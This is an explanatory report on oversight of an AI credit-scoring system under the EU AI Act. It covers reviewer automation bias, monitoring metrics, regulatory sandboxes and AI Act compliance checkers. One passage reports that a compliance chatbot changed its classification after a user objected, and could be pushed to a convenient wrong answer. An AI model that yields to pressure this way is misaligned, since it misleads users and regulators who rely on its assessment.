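Reassessment from scratch is probably the best starting point, with a small lending experiment to check the results. The sample has to be large enough to support the decision. If the officers reassess 100 borderline refusals and find 20 wrong, the true rate could be from 13% to 29%, and at 13% the borderline review would do more harm than good. If they find 200 wrong among 1,000, the range narrows to between 18% and 23%, all of which is above the break-even point.

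### Designing the reviewers' work

The information shown to reviewers can change the kind of mistakes they make without changing how many they make. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, asked 290 people to judge whether a theme was present in a set of 16 words. Some got a recommendation from a simulated AI that was right 70% of the time. Others got no recommendation but could explore evidence for different interpretations, and a control group had no AI.

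Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. But people who saw a recommendation needed less evidence before they decided that a theme was present, especially if it came with an explanation. Those who saw only evidence kept roughly the same standard as people without AI. Knowing more about the task improved people's judgements but did not prevent this shift.

Word puzzles are very different from loan applications, and the participants were not professionals. Still, the experiment is a good reason to count the two kinds of error separately. It also found that people worked more slowly without a recommendation, taking 48.5 seconds per puzzle instead of 28.9. If the lender's reviews slowed by the same proportion, the borderline cases would take about 2,800 hours instead of 1,670.

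Hiding the software's recommendation would not be enough for this lender, because if every case in the queue is a refusal, reviewers know the recommendation before they open the file. The lender could mix in some borderline approvals, so that reviewers have to make up their own minds. Reviewers might also catch some loans that the lender should not grant.

The EDPS's suggestion that reviewers record their own judgement first is an example of cognitive forcing. According to the research reviewed in *AI Watchdog* (2026), such measures reduce automation bias more reliably than explanations do in simple one-off decisions. But in an experiment in which 373 people assessed psychiatric patients' risk of violence, three such measures failed, particularly among participants who do not enjoy effortful thinking. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) also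 found that stricter measures led to better decisions, but people found the software harder to use. The lender should therefore test the measure on its own reviewers before relying on it.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that reviewers give a reason whether they agree or disagree with the system, and that someone audit a sample of the agreements. If only an override requires a written reason, agreeing is always the quickest way to finish a case, which gives reviewers an incentive to approve everything. The same work suggests showing a range instead of a single number, because a reviewer who sees "555 to 590" is less likely to treat a score of 571 as exact.

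In four workshops reported in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), psychologists and computer scientists checked an AI's marking of student tests. Participants had 20 minutes for two exercises with 41 answers each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about concentrating on borderline cases, or on the kinds of answer that the AI tended to mark wrongly. The workshops were small and mostly recorded how people felt about the task, but they suggest that reviewing a queue of borderline cases is more satisfying and a better use of time.

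In a longer related field study, *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) followed eight university tutors for three months as the tutors reviewed a learning assistant's conversations with 159 students. The tutors found the work repetitive and did not know whether their feedback had any effect. After two months, the researchers added six features. The tutors particularly liked a filter for choosing conversations and a page for discussing cases with colleagues. They still doubted that their work mattered, and their doubt had some basis, because the university had used their feedback to change the assistant only once.

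The tutors also contradicted one another, and sometimes themselves, about what counted as a bad answer. The researchers conclude that better software cannot solve this, because someone in charge has to decide what the assistant should do. The lender has the same task. If one officer treats seven months in a job as a serious risk and another ignores it, an override depends on which of them opens the file. The lender should write down what makes a refusal wrong, have officers discuss difficult cases, and tell them every month which of their overrides changed the model or the policy.

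*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that overseers gradually lose the skills oversight requires, because the machine now does the work that kept them in practice. The lender can counter this by having each officer assess a few applications a week from scratch. If it picks these at random from the refusals, the officers' assessments also provide the estimate of hidden errors.

### Recording and monitoring the decisions

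Annex IV requires the technical documentation to cover any trade-offs the provider made in meeting the Act's requirements. For the choice of model, the lender should record both default rates, the 0.3-point margin, the date it set the margin, the reasoning behind the €270, and the name of the manager who approved it. Toolkits such as the one Punzi and colleagues developed for recruitment can help with the rest of the file.

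The lender must also monitor the system after it goes into use, under Article 72, and the European Commission has to publish guidance on this, according to FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026). The case suggests what to measure:

| Measure | Expected | When the lender acts |
|---|---|---|
| Borrowers who default | 4.2% | Above 4.5% |
| Borderline refusals that are wrong | 20% | Below 15% or above 25% |
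| Clear refusals that are wrong | 3% | Above 5% |
| Wrong refusals that reviewers correct | 60% | Below 50% |
| Right refusals that reviewers overturn | 10% | Above 13% |
| Letters with a wrong main reason | None | One or more |

The error rate among borderline refusals needs a lower limit too. If an improved model got only 10% of them wrong, the same reviewers would increase the number of errors from 1,000 to 1,300. The lender would then have to narrow the borderline group or train its reviewers better.

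Most of these figures are available within weeks, but defaults can take a year or more to appear. Until then, the lender can track how many borrowers miss one of their first three payments. It should also break down every figure by groups such as women and men, because a stable average can hide a worsening result for one group.

### Sandboxes and compliance checkers

The lender's least certain legal judgement is that reviewing a quarter of its refusals satisfies Article 14. It could ask an authority about this in a regulatory sandbox, a scheme in which a company develops and tests an AI system under official supervision for a limited time. Each member state must have at least one sandbox running by 2 August 2027, only four months before the high-risk rules apply to credit scoring. A lender that needs an answer before those rules take effect should therefore apply early.

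The AI Omnibus provides for data protection authorities to take part when a system in a sandbox processes personal data. This would let the lender discuss Article 14 of the AI Act and Article 22 of the GDPR together. The European Parliament notes that the AI Office may also set up an EU-level sandbox with priority access for smaller companies. But that sandbox is for systems the Office supervises, such as those whose developer also makes the underlying general-purpose model, so the lender has to use a national one.

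A company that follows the agreed plan and the authority's guidance in good faith does not risk fines under the Act, but it remains liable for any harm it causes. Under Article 60, companies can also test high-risk systems in real conditions outside a sandbox for up to six months, with one extension of up to six more. That is long enough to learn whether people understand the letter and how often reviewers overturn correct refusals, but too short to measure most defaults.

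Small companies may want to use a free online compliance checker instead. *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers* (Tao, Kahraman and colleagues, 2026) examined 12 of these tools, ranging from questionnaires to chatbots. Ten covered the rules for deciding whether a system is high-risk, but only four or five covered each of Articles 9 to 15, which contain the requirements on explanation, oversight and accuracy. Only three covered the fundamental rights assessment that a credit scorer must carry out.

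The researchers also collected 48 reports from eight of the checkers on six invented systems. On average, 65% of the sentences in a report contained a hedge such as "may" or "likely". Some hedging is reasonable, because the law often depends on facts the checker lacks, but the reports often did not identify the missing fact. They usually named a duty without explaining how to meet it.

None of the 12 tools checked whether a user's answers were complete or consistent. One chatbot classified a system as prohibited when running on GPT-4o, but correctly classified it as high-risk when running on GPT-5. In another conversation, the chatbot changed its answer to the correct one after the user objected. However, a lender that wanted its software classified as a tool for holiday loans could keep objecting until the chatbot gave that answer.

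Tao and colleagues selected the tools in September 2025 and did not establish a legally correct answer for every output, so their figures are a better measure of the tools' coverage than of their error rate. Newer models may give better answers, but no checker can show how many of this lender's refusals are wrong unless someone has measured it. Tao and colleagues advise companies to use the tools for a first orientation, not as evidence of compliance. The lender can use a checker to confirm in ten minutes that credit scoring is high-risk, which is the easiest of its decisions.

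### When not to use the system

The lender should decide in advance what would make it abandon the project, because after two years of development it will find reasons to continue. One test is to compare the new system with the present process. If credit officers now decide every application and produce 2,000 wrong outcomes a year among the people they refuse, the new system's 2,390 would be worse. Faster decisions might still justify the new system, but the lender would have to make that argument openly.

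A lender should not use the system if it cannot give refused applicants the true reasons, or if nobody has both the time and the authority to reverse a refusal. It also should not use the system for a group whose remaining risk is unacceptable, even if the average risk across all applicants is acceptable. Suppose 25% of refusals are wrong among applicants who moved to the country within the past two years, and more data does not help because their credit histories are short everywhere. The lender could then have credit officers assess these applicants and use the system for everyone else.

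That solution is fair only if the officers do better and the newcomers do not wait much longer for an answer. If newcomers wait three weeks while others get a loan in a day, the lender has replaced one disadvantage with another.

### A language model or a medical device instead

If the lender used a large language model to read bank statements and decide on loans, the stated reasons for refusals would probably be wrong much more often. If the main reason were wrong for 30% of refusals, 12,000 people a year would be affected. At €270 each, avoiding these errors would be worth €3.24 million, the cost of 1,080 defaults. The lender should then prefer the interpretable model even if its default rate were 1.8 percentage points higher.

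In a better design, the language model would only extract figures such as income and repayments from the statements, and the additive model would do the scoring. The lender would have to repeat its tests after every update to the language model. The lender could also use a language model as a chatbot that tells people how their answers might affect their chances. The European Commission does not class such a chatbot as high-risk as long as it takes no part in the assessment.

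More of the decisions change for a medical device, such as software that looks for tumours on scans. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify which of the manufacturer's duties it will limit because product law already protects people equally well, so the manufacturer may not know its exact duties before then. The explanation is mainly for the doctor. The acceptable loss of accuracy would be far smaller, because hardly anyone would accept 120 more missed tumours a year in return for clearer explanations.

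A hospital with the same error rates as the lender, however, could reasonably have a doctor check every scan that the software marks as clear, because a missed tumour can easily be more than 5.4 times as harmful as an unnecessary follow-up scan. The hospital can also find out later whether the doctor was right, because a missed tumour eventually produces symptoms.
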